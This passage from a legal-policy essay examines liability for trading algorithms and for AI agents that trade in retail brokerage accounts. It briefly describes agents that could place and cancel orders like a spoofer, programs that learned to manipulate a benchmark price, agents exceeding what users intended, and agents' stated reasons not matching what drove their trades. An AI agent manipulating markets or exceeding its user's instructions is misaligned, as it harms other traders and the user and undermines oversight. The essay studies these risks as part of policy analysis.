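The later article makes the case for liability more complete but also undermines part of Yadav's earlier argument. In 2016 she justified strict liability partly by saying that exchanges were uniquely placed to watch the market. By 2019 she was arguing that fragmentation prevented exchanges from overseeing it effectively. If so, liability would have to push trading venues to build a joint system of supervision, which is harder than making them use powers they already have.

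### Slowing trading down

Yadav's other remedy is to limit the damage by slowing trading down. Eric Budish, Peter Cramton and John Shim have proposed that exchanges collect orders and process them in periodic batches. Daniel Fricke and Austin Gerig put the best interval between trades at 0.2 to 0.9 seconds. Yadav suggests more targeted limits, for volatile periods and for moments when important news is due. She gives the example of a burst of trading in Treasury futures just before a government jobs report, which set off an automatic halt of almost four seconds. (She dates it to January 10, 2013, but the source in her footnote is from January 10, 2014.)

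Slower trading would work differently from insurance. Suppose it cut the harm in the example from $50 million to $10 million without affecting profits. The firm with $5 million to lose would still choose the complex program. But that program would be worth $1.5 million a year after subtracting all the harm it caused, compared with $0.9 million for the simple one, so the firm's choice would no longer be bad for everyone else.

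Yadav calls these ideas speculative and names some limits. Traders slowed in one company's shares might move to a close competitor's. Typing errors, collusion and trades with oneself would continue. She suggests that speed limits might have reduced the harm at Knight Capital, but Knight's software sent bad orders for 45 minutes, so pauses of less than a second would have done little. An automatic limit on the firm's total orders would have done much more.

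### The FAIRR Act

In December 2023 Senators Mark Warner, a Democrat, and John Kennedy, a Republican, proposed the *Financial Artificial Intelligence Risk Reduction Act* (U.S. Senate, 2023), or FAIRR Act. The bill covered anyone who deployed an AI model or caused someone else to deploy it. It would treat that person as having whatever state of mind an offense under federal securities law requires. The person would be liable for the model's conduct as if they had engaged in it directly, "unless such person took reasonable steps" to prevent it. Those steps could include enforcing written policies "reasonably designed" to prevent violations, which is close to the wording of the Market Access Rule.

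Under that clause, a prosecutor in a case involving a program like those in the Michigan benchmark experiment would not have to show what anyone at the firm knew. The firm would have to show that it had tried to prevent manipulation, perhaps by testing how the program behaved when it held a benchmark contract and by limiting the program's trades while the benchmark was being set.

Rauterberg first describes the clause as strict liability with an exception, then says that it would essentially replace scienter with negligence. A careful firm would escape liability, as it does under negligence. The main difference is who must prove whether the firm was careful, which matters when only the firm understands its program. In an ordinary negligence case, the plaintiff must show that the defendant was careless, whereas the word "unless" suggests that the firm would have to show that it was careful.

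The liability clause makes proof easier, but it doesn't include the lighter penalties that Rauterberg associates with the bill. A careless deployer would be liable "to the same extent" as someone who manipulated the market directly. The only section on penalty amounts would allow them to triple when a violation involved machine-manipulated media, such as deepfakes.

The clause would not have settled every manipulation case either. As Rauterberg explains, the law requires a manipulative act as well as scienter, and both can be hard to prove against a learning algorithm. The bill would have removed only the state-of-mind requirement. A court would still have had to decide whether a series of genuine purchases that raised a benchmark was manipulative.

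The bill cites no legal scholarship. Rauterberg says that his research with colleagues partly inspired it, and their 2021 draft cites Yadav, so her work may have influenced the bill indirectly. Her objections still apply to it. If a careful firm's program did great harm anyway, the reasonable-steps defense would protect the firm, and the victims would get nothing. If a careless firm couldn't pay everything it owed, its victims would get only part of the money, because the bill required neither insurance nor extra capital. The bill did forbid waivers of AI developers' liability for design defects, so a small trading firm or its victims might be able to sue a richer developer, but they would still have to prove the defect.

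The bill failed. LegiScan's *FAIRR Act* page lists committee hearings but no vote, and the *FAIRR Act* (2023) entry in AGORA, a database of AI legislation, marks the bill as defunct. In July 2026 Senator Warner's office (2026) said he planned to reintroduce it. He and Kennedy did so on August 6 as the U.S. Senate's *Financial Artificial Intelligence Risk Reduction Act* (2026). Like the first bill, it went to the Banking Committee.

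The new version may rely less on liability. According to the summary in PolicyRisk's *FAIRR Act*, it would give the SEC 180 days to write rules requiring brokers, dealers, exchanges and others to test and monitor their AI, keep people in charge of it and limit what it may do. The summary also says that using AI would not excuse a firm from securities law, but it doesn't mention deemed scienter or a reasonable-steps defense. The summary lists no votes so far.

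Other senators, Mike Rounds and Martin Heinrich, have proposed loosening the rules. Their bill would let financial institutions test AI products without an immediate risk of enforcement if they met requirements on transparency, consumer protection and national security, according to PYMNTS's *Senator Reintroduces Bill to Create AI Regulatory Sandbox for Financial Services*.

### Blame and payment

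Strict liability can make someone pay for harm without proof that anyone did wrong. The philosopher Andreas Matthias was more concerned with whether it is fair to hold anyone responsible at all. In *The Responsibility Gap* (2004), he argued that people are responsible for a machine's behavior only if they can predict and control it well enough. The maker or operator of an ordinary machine usually can, but a machine that keeps learning while in use may behave in ways that neither could have predicted. Matthias concluded that it would be unfair to hold either of them morally responsible or liable. Since he thought it unrealistic to give up such machines, he saw a gap that traditional ideas of responsibility could not close.

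In *Technology with No Human Responsibility?* (2015), the technology ethicist Deborah Johnson argued that learning machines do not make a responsibility gap inevitable, because it depends on human choices, including how people design the machines and whom they make answerable for them. On this view, a firm can be to blame for deploying a trading program whose behavior it could not predict. That is a good answer to the claim that nobody is responsible for anything. But releasing a program too soon is a different wrong from manipulating a market, and most people would probably think it a lesser one.

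Matthias's claim about legal liability is harder to defend than his claim about moral blame. The law has long made people who keep wild animals pay for injuries they could not predict or prevent. It can do the same to the owner of a learning machine who meant no harm.

Yadav worries about a gap in deterrence and compensation, which can exist even when there is no gap in blame. Navinder Sarao admitted to spoofing, so he clearly deserves some blame, but even if he had caused the entire Flash Crash, he could never have paid for the losses. Conversely, if a rich bank's learning program unexpectedly manipulated a benchmark, perhaps nobody at the bank would deserve blame, but the bank could still compensate everyone the program had hurt. Yadav's problem also arises with preset algorithms, whereas Matthias's arises only with algorithms that learn.

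### Strict liability for autonomous machines

In *Machines Without Principals*, Vladeck (2014) proposes strict liability for a narrow class of driverless car accidents. He argues that existing law can deal with most accidents involving these cars, even when engineers can't find the fault. A court can infer that a product is defective when many similar failures occur. Engineers never found a specific defect behind the sudden acceleration of some Toyota cars, but the company paid $1.3 billion to settle a class action by owners.

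The harder case is a rare failure that nobody can explain. Vladeck imagines a woman who runs in front of a driverless car. Its designers programmed it to avoid hitting people, even if it has to swerve into a wall, but it brakes gently and hits her. All its parts are working, and she has little chance of proving that another design would have been better.

For such cases, Vladeck wants strict liability "completely uncoupled from notions of fault". He expects driverless cars to be much safer than human drivers, so his argument is not that they are unusually dangerous. He argues that an innocent person should not bear the loss, and that the makers can spread the cost through their prices. He adds that everyone would save money on lawyers and experts, and that manufacturers could plan better under a predictable rule. Because the failure might lie in a sensor or in software from another company,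 he suggests making all the firms that helped build the car jointly liable.

Anat Lior makes a different argument for strict liability, based on agency law, in *AI Entities as AI Agents* (2020). She argues that the law should treat an AI system as the agent of the people who use it and hold them liable for it much as employers are liable for their employees. Vladeck, by contrast, doubts that a truly autonomous machine is anyone's agent. Lior does not start from Yadav's work on financial markets. Matthias, Johnson and Vladeck could not have cited Yadav's 2016 article because they all published before it.

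Vladeck's case for strict liability does not apply easily to trading. A car maker sells many cars, and its accidents mostly happen one at a time, so it can cover them by adding a small charge to each car, much like Yadav's toy maker. A trading firm may go for years without a serious error and then face one enormous bill. The people who lose money are also less clearly innocent bystanders, because many are professional traders who might have profited from another firm's mistake. American courts usually refuse tort damages to strangers whose only loss is financial, so victims of a market error that spreads would probably need a statute to help them.

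Vladeck mentions an arrangement that might suit trading better. Under a 1986 law, a federal fund financed by a tax on vaccines compensates people injured by certain childhood vaccines without requiring them to prove fault. Yadav's disruption fund would work similarly, with exchanges in place of vaccine makers. But a flat tax charges safe and dangerous products the same amount, so a fund for trading losses would need to charge more for riskier programs if it were also meant to deter risky trading.

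## Applying the trading comparison to general-purpose AI agents

The programs in Yadav's article belong to trading firms. In 2026, retail brokers began letting ordinary customers connect their accounts to general-purpose AI agents. These agents, usually built on a language model, carry out many kinds of tasks with little supervision, so the same agent may both write software and buy shares.

### AI agents in brokerage accounts

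Robinhood, an American broker with about 29 million customers, opened its platform to outside agents in May 2026. Customers connect an agent such as Claude or ChatGPT through the Model Context Protocol, an open standard that lets AI systems use other companies' software. According to Robinhood's *Agentic Trading overview*, the agent can read the details of all the customer's Robinhood accounts but can trade only in a separate account opened for it. A customer might tell it to buy $100 of a stock every time the price falls 2 percent in a day, which is close to a preset algorithm written in English. Or the customer might tell it to read the news and build a portfolio of little-known AI suppliers, in which case the agent has to choose what to buy.

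In late September Robinhood began offering all its customers a ready-made agent that takes no technical skill to set up. Customers pick a model from OpenAI or Anthropic and can give it standing instructions, such as to look for opportunities overnight (Roberts, 2026, *Robinhood just rolled out trading agents to millions*). More than 150,000 customers had already opened accounts for the earlier tool, and Robinhood counted nearly 30 million agent transactions a day. That would be about 200 a day per account, so the figure probably includes requests for information as well as trades. Customers can cap how much the agent trades, and they can either approve each order or let it trade without asking.

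Robinhood puts the responsibility on the customer. When it launched the first tool, Robinhood (2026) said it "does not control, supervise, monitor, recommend, or audit" the agents. *Getting to Know your (AI) Agent* (Adoni, 2026) quotes a spokesperson as saying that customers were "solely responsible" for how the agents are built and what they do. Under Robinhood's *Friday Agent Agreement*, customers who test an agent with real money accept responsibility for everything that happens in the account.

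According to Roberts, Robinhood holds that hosting an agent isn't financial advice, and that taking an agent's suggestions is like asking a friend or the internet, though a friend, unlike the agent, doesn't usually place the order. Robinhood's position was easier to defend in May, when customers brought their own agents, than in September, when Robinhood supplied the agent and chose which models to offer.

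### Who could be liable

A contract between Robinhood and its customer can settle which of them bears a loss, but it can't bind a stranger who lost money because of the agent's trades, or stop a regulator from bringing charges against Robinhood or the customer. At least four parties might be liable, though one company can fill more than one role.

| Party | What it controls | Main difficulty in holding it liable |
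|---|---|---|
| Customer | The instruction, the money at stake, and whether the agent must ask first | May not have wanted or expected the trade, and may have little money |
| Broker | Access to the market, limits on orders, and disconnection of the agent | Can argue that the agent acts for the customer |
| Agent builder | The software and standing instructions that turn a model's output into orders | May have no direct dealings with the people who lost money |
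| Model developer | The model's training and testing | Supplies a general tool and may not know how others use it |

In LexBlog's *Agents at the Gate* (2026), lawyers at Husch Blackwell write that it is unsettled whether an AI agent that picks trades is giving "investment advice" under federal law and, if so, which company is the adviser. They expect a dispute like the one over whether people who write cryptocurrency software are liable for how others use it, which went through years of litigation without a clear answer.

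In June, Representatives Foster and Sherman and five other House Democrats sent the SEC 13 questions, including whether a broker's duties shrink when a customer uses an outside AI agent and what liability AI developers bear (Foster and Sherman, 2026). They requested answers by July 31, but *Why Is the SEC So Silent About Agentic Trading?* (elmerdata.ai, 2026) found no public reply as of August 13. According to The Decoder's *Robinhood lets AI agents trade shares and make credit card purchases*, FINRA has warned that agents may go beyond what their users intended, and recommends that brokers track what agents do and decide where human oversight is needed.

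Britain's Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) has been more definite. On November 24 it published *Our approach to Agentic AI* (2026), which sets out its expectations for firms, technology providers and social media platforms. It reminded firms using agents that regulatory obligations remain with the business and its senior managers, as Professional Adviser's *FCA warning on agentic AI* (2026) reported. Albu's *FCA sets out expectations for agentic AI in financial services* (2026) says some agent products may need authorization at launch. This leaves open what an outside model developer owes to someone the agent has harmed.

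### Manipulation that nobody intended

Davis Polk's *Agentic AI and securities law* (2026) reports that Joe Hall, a partner at the law firm, argued in June that AI agents threaten manipulation law in a "particularly direct way" because the law assumes an actor who means to mislead the market. In an earlier article in the same series, Davis Polk quotes him as saying that securities enforcement depends on attributing conduct to people and judging their intent and control. Hall wants Congress to act promptly, and Davis Polk reports that in the last article he contrasts this with the trial-and-error enforcement that regulators used for cryptocurrency.

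Spoofing shows the problem most clearly, because the intent to cancel is part of the offense. A customer could ask an agent only for a good price, and the agent could then place and withdraw orders just as a spoofer does. The Husch Blackwell lawyers note that CFTC staff reminded firms in December 2024 that existing duties apply to AI, but the staff did not explain whose intent would count.

Hall's problem differs from the one Yadav described. In her main examples, people wrote the disruptive instruction, and the law didn't treat it as deceitful. With an AI agent, perhaps nobody wrote such an instruction. Hall's problem is closer to the benchmark experiment, in which programs rewarded for profit learned to manipulate a price.

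### Unpredictability and speed

Yadav attributed the unpredictability of trading algorithms to the market, but AI agents are also unpredictable in themselves. Adoni describes recent public contests in which leading models traded with real money. Most lost money and traded too much, and their decisions varied widely even when they had the same instructions.

Yadav thought errors unavoidable partly because nobody has time to approve each trade. But a customer whose agent is about to buy $200 of Ford shares has time to read the order, and a company whose agent is about to delete a database has time to review the deletion. Her argument therefore doesn't necessarily apply more strongly to agents than to trading algorithms. If the company turned off the approval step to save effort, a court can ask whether that was reasonable, as it would in an ordinary negligence case.

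Yadav's reasoning holds better for agents that must act faster than people can check them. Sarah Breeden, a deputy governor of the Bank of England, expects this of trading agents. She said in June that human approval was unrealistic at their speed, according to Adoni.

Yadav also argued that a trading firm, unlike a toy maker, can't estimate what its errors will cost. A company whose model handles millions of requests is more like the toy maker, at least for common errors, because it can give the model the same instruction a thousand times and count the bad results. Rare disasters would still be hard to estimate, as they are for trading firms.

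### Instructions and logs as evidence

Yadav's complaint that investigators can't make sense of trading data applies less to AI agents, because customers instruct them in plain language. A request to "make it look as if there are lots of buyers" would be better evidence of intent than most trading code. Robinhood told Adoni that its support staff can review what a customer asked for and what the agent did.

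With outside agents, Robinhood has the orders, but the AI company may have the conversation that led to them. Christiana Aristidou, a lawyer Adoni interviewed, thinks the first question in a lawsuit may be whether anyone can reconstruct what happened. That would require the customer's original instruction, the data the agent received, the version of the agent and any warnings from the broker.

Good records of an agent's instructions don't help much if the instructions were innocent. An instruction such as "Earn as much as you can by Friday" reveals no more about manipulation than the profit reward did in the benchmark experiment. Many agents also write out reasons for their actions, but a model generates those too, and they may not reflect what produced the trade.

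A builder can tell a language-model agent in words not to place orders it expects to cancel, and can test whether it complies. Leaving out that instruction would be some evidence of carelessness. Releasing the agent after it had repeatedly failed the test would be stronger evidence of carelessness, and perhaps evidence of recklessness.

Mukherjee and Chang (2026), in *Operational Agency*, propose a more systematic way to use this kind of evidence. Courts would examine how an AI system pursues goals as a proxy for intent, how it makes predictions as a proxy for foresight, and its safety features as a proxy for care. A causal graph would then link the system's behavior to the choices of its developers, deployers and users. The purpose is to trace human fault without treating the system as a legal person.

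The proxy for care is the most convincing, because people choose an agent's safety features. The proxy for intent is much less convincing, because an agent may steadily pursue a manipulative plan when its user wanted only to make money. A fraud case would still need evidence about the user.

### Shared blame and the ability to pay

Yadav thought it hard to divide blame among trading programs because nobody could say what each should have done in a crisis. But when a single AI agent causes the harm, the customer, broker, builder and developer have different jobs, so a court can ask whether the customer set a sensible limit, whether the broker enforced it, and whether the builder and developer tested their work. Yadav's argument is therefore weaker in this case, even though more companies are involved.

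The trading comparison applies better when agents deal with other agents. The trade body UK Finance (2025) warned that a flaw in one agent can spread errors through others and make the source hard to find. Mukherjee and Chang imagine a user who asks an agent for a report on market trends. The agent creates several more agents, which copy large amounts of copyrighted material. The user never asked for that, the developer can say it supplied a general tool with many lawful uses, and nobody can sue the agents.

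Yadav's concern about defendants who can't pay applies strongly to retail customers. Suppose a customer's agent with $5,000 to trade floods a thinly traded stock with orders it then cancels, and other traders lose $200,000. If only the customer were liable, most of the loss would go uncompensated, and the builder, who could have prevented it, would have little reason to change the agent. Yadav wanted to require exchanges to contribute, and a broker that offers its own agent is in much the same position, although her proposal did not cover such brokers.

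### Contagion among agents

Yadav thought trouble could spread through markets in part because similar programs tend to react alike. AI agents may increase this risk because many customers use the same few models. Of ten major brokers and platforms that let customers connect agents, nine allow Claude, according to Adoni. Foster and Sherman asked the SEC whether it had studied the risk that agents trained on similar data would trade alike, and Breeden has raised a similar concern.

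The trading contests are some evidence against the idea that customers who use the same model will trade together. If models make very different decisions from the same instructions, those customers' trades may differ too. They are more likely to trade together when their agents all read the same false report, like the old story about United Airlines that sent its shares down in 2008.

The effect would depend heavily on the number of customers involved. If each of the 150,000 early accounts sold $2,000 of shares, the total would be $300 million. If a tenth of Robinhood's customers each sold that amount, the total would be $5.8 billion, more than the roughly $4 billion of futures that the Kansas fund was selling before the Flash Crash.

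Yadav's point about linked exchanges applies equally to orders placed by agents. Her point about high-frequency traders leaving the market applies less, because other traders don't depend on retail customers being there. Her contagion argument largely holds for agents that trade, but nobody yet knows how large the effect will be. Gong (2026) considers the research too fragmented to give a good understanding of how AI agents will affect markets. *The Mills Review*, an FCA report on AI in retail finance, expects risks to shift from harm within single firms toward system-wide harm as people delegate more, and calls for AI tools to help the regulator detect the latter.

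Outside markets, many agents can fail at once without any contagion. A flaw that makes a model reveal passwords may expose a million users, even though none of their agents has reacted to another. Yadav's objection that harm is out of proportion to fault is weaker here, since the developer repeated the same fault for every user and could have corrected it for all of them at once. The usual comparison of costs and benefits can include the number of users affected, because a test that protects a million users is worth more than one that protects ten.

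### Stopping an agent

Yadav wanted to make exchanges liable partly because they can pause trading for everyone. Breeden has said that officials are considering kill switches and circuit breakers for trading agents. A broker can already refuse an agent's orders or disconnect it, so Yadav's reasoning about exchanges carries over fairly well to brokers. How quickly the broker noticed the problem would still matter, and the broker Robinhood warns that AI-driven strategies may be difficult to stop in real time.

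Outside financial markets, an AI agent often has no equivalent of an exchange. The company that runs the model can cut off one user, but it may not see the damage, which happens on someone else's computers. Withdrawing the model would interrupt many harmless tasks. If the developer has published the model for anyone to download, nobody can switch off every copy. Yadav's remedy therefore mostly fails outside markets, except where an intermediary such as a bank can hold a suspicious payment before it causes harm.

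### Harm outside financial markets

The intent problem is central to Yadav's article because securities fraud requires scienter. Most people who sue over an injury don't have to prove intent. If a warehouse agent sends a forklift into a worker, the worker's lawyer can argue that someone was careless. Some claims about rights don't require intent either. US housing law, for example, has allowed people to challenge a policy for its discriminatory effects. Yadav's argument about intent doesn't apply to these claims, though a similar problem arises for crimes that require a guilty mind.

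Yadav's argument about negligence is harder to dismiss, because someone injured by an agent may get no compensation if its developer was careful. But the rule that usually prevents strangers from suing over purely financial losses doesn't apply to injury claims.

Ramakrishnan, in *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence*, would narrow that difference by having courts extend the duty of care to economic and emotional injury when a model behaves much as a person does in committing a serious wrong. An agent that tricked someone out of their savings would be a clear example. Manipulation through genuine trades would be harder to judge, because the trades may look the same whether a person is manipulating the price or simply buying shares. To compare the agent's conduct with human manipulation, a court would have to distinguish manipulation from ordinary trading, which usually depends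 on intent.

### Whether negligence law can cope

Ramakrishnan's 2026 article is a qualified defense of negligence as the main form of tort liability for general-purpose models. He thinks a flexible standard suits systems that people use in so many ways. He also argues that negligence better accounts for benefits to people other than the developer. A developer who had to pay for all the harm a model caused, but earned only part of the value it created, might hold back a model that did more good than harm. By contrast, he cites Renee Henson as a defender of strict liability for catastrophic harm caused by AI.

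He would also make negligence easier to prove. If a model did something much like an intentional tort or a crime, or clearly fell short of the safety people could legitimately expect, the victim could take the case to a jury without further evidence of what the developer did wrong. This would help victims who can't examine the model's training, though they could still lose.

In *Liability for AI Agents*, Herbosch (2025) is more confident in existing law, arguing that AI mostly resembles traditional products and that tort law needs only targeted changes. Courts already handle uncertain causes in medical malpractice cases, where a patient might not have recovered even with proper treatment, and he thinks they can do the same for AI. He would also treat inadequate training data as a manufacturing defect. This change is larger than it sounds, because American law generally holds manufacturers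 strictly liable for such defects.

Mukherjee and Chang think the existing rules are much less adequate. They cite Matthias on the responsibility gap and Bathaee on foreseeability, and argue that an agent's autonomy hides the intent and foresight that courts look for in people. Herbosch rejects the idea that unpredictability by itself defeats a claim. He is more persuasive about ordinary accidents, since a company can foresee that an agent will sometimes make mistakes without knowing which ones, but Mukherjee and Chang are more persuasive about offenses that require a particular person to have wanted or known something. Herbosch also limits his article to systems that perform specific tasks, so his argument may not apply to agents that do almost anything a user asks.

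Ramakrishnan doubts that liability is enough, even with his changes, because it can discourage developers from investigating risks and disclosing what they find. A developer that tests an agent a thousand times and finds ten dangerous results has created evidence that a victim could use against it, which it could have avoided by not testing. He therefore wants government bodies or neutral experts to have the power to ensure that developers investigate and reduce risks.
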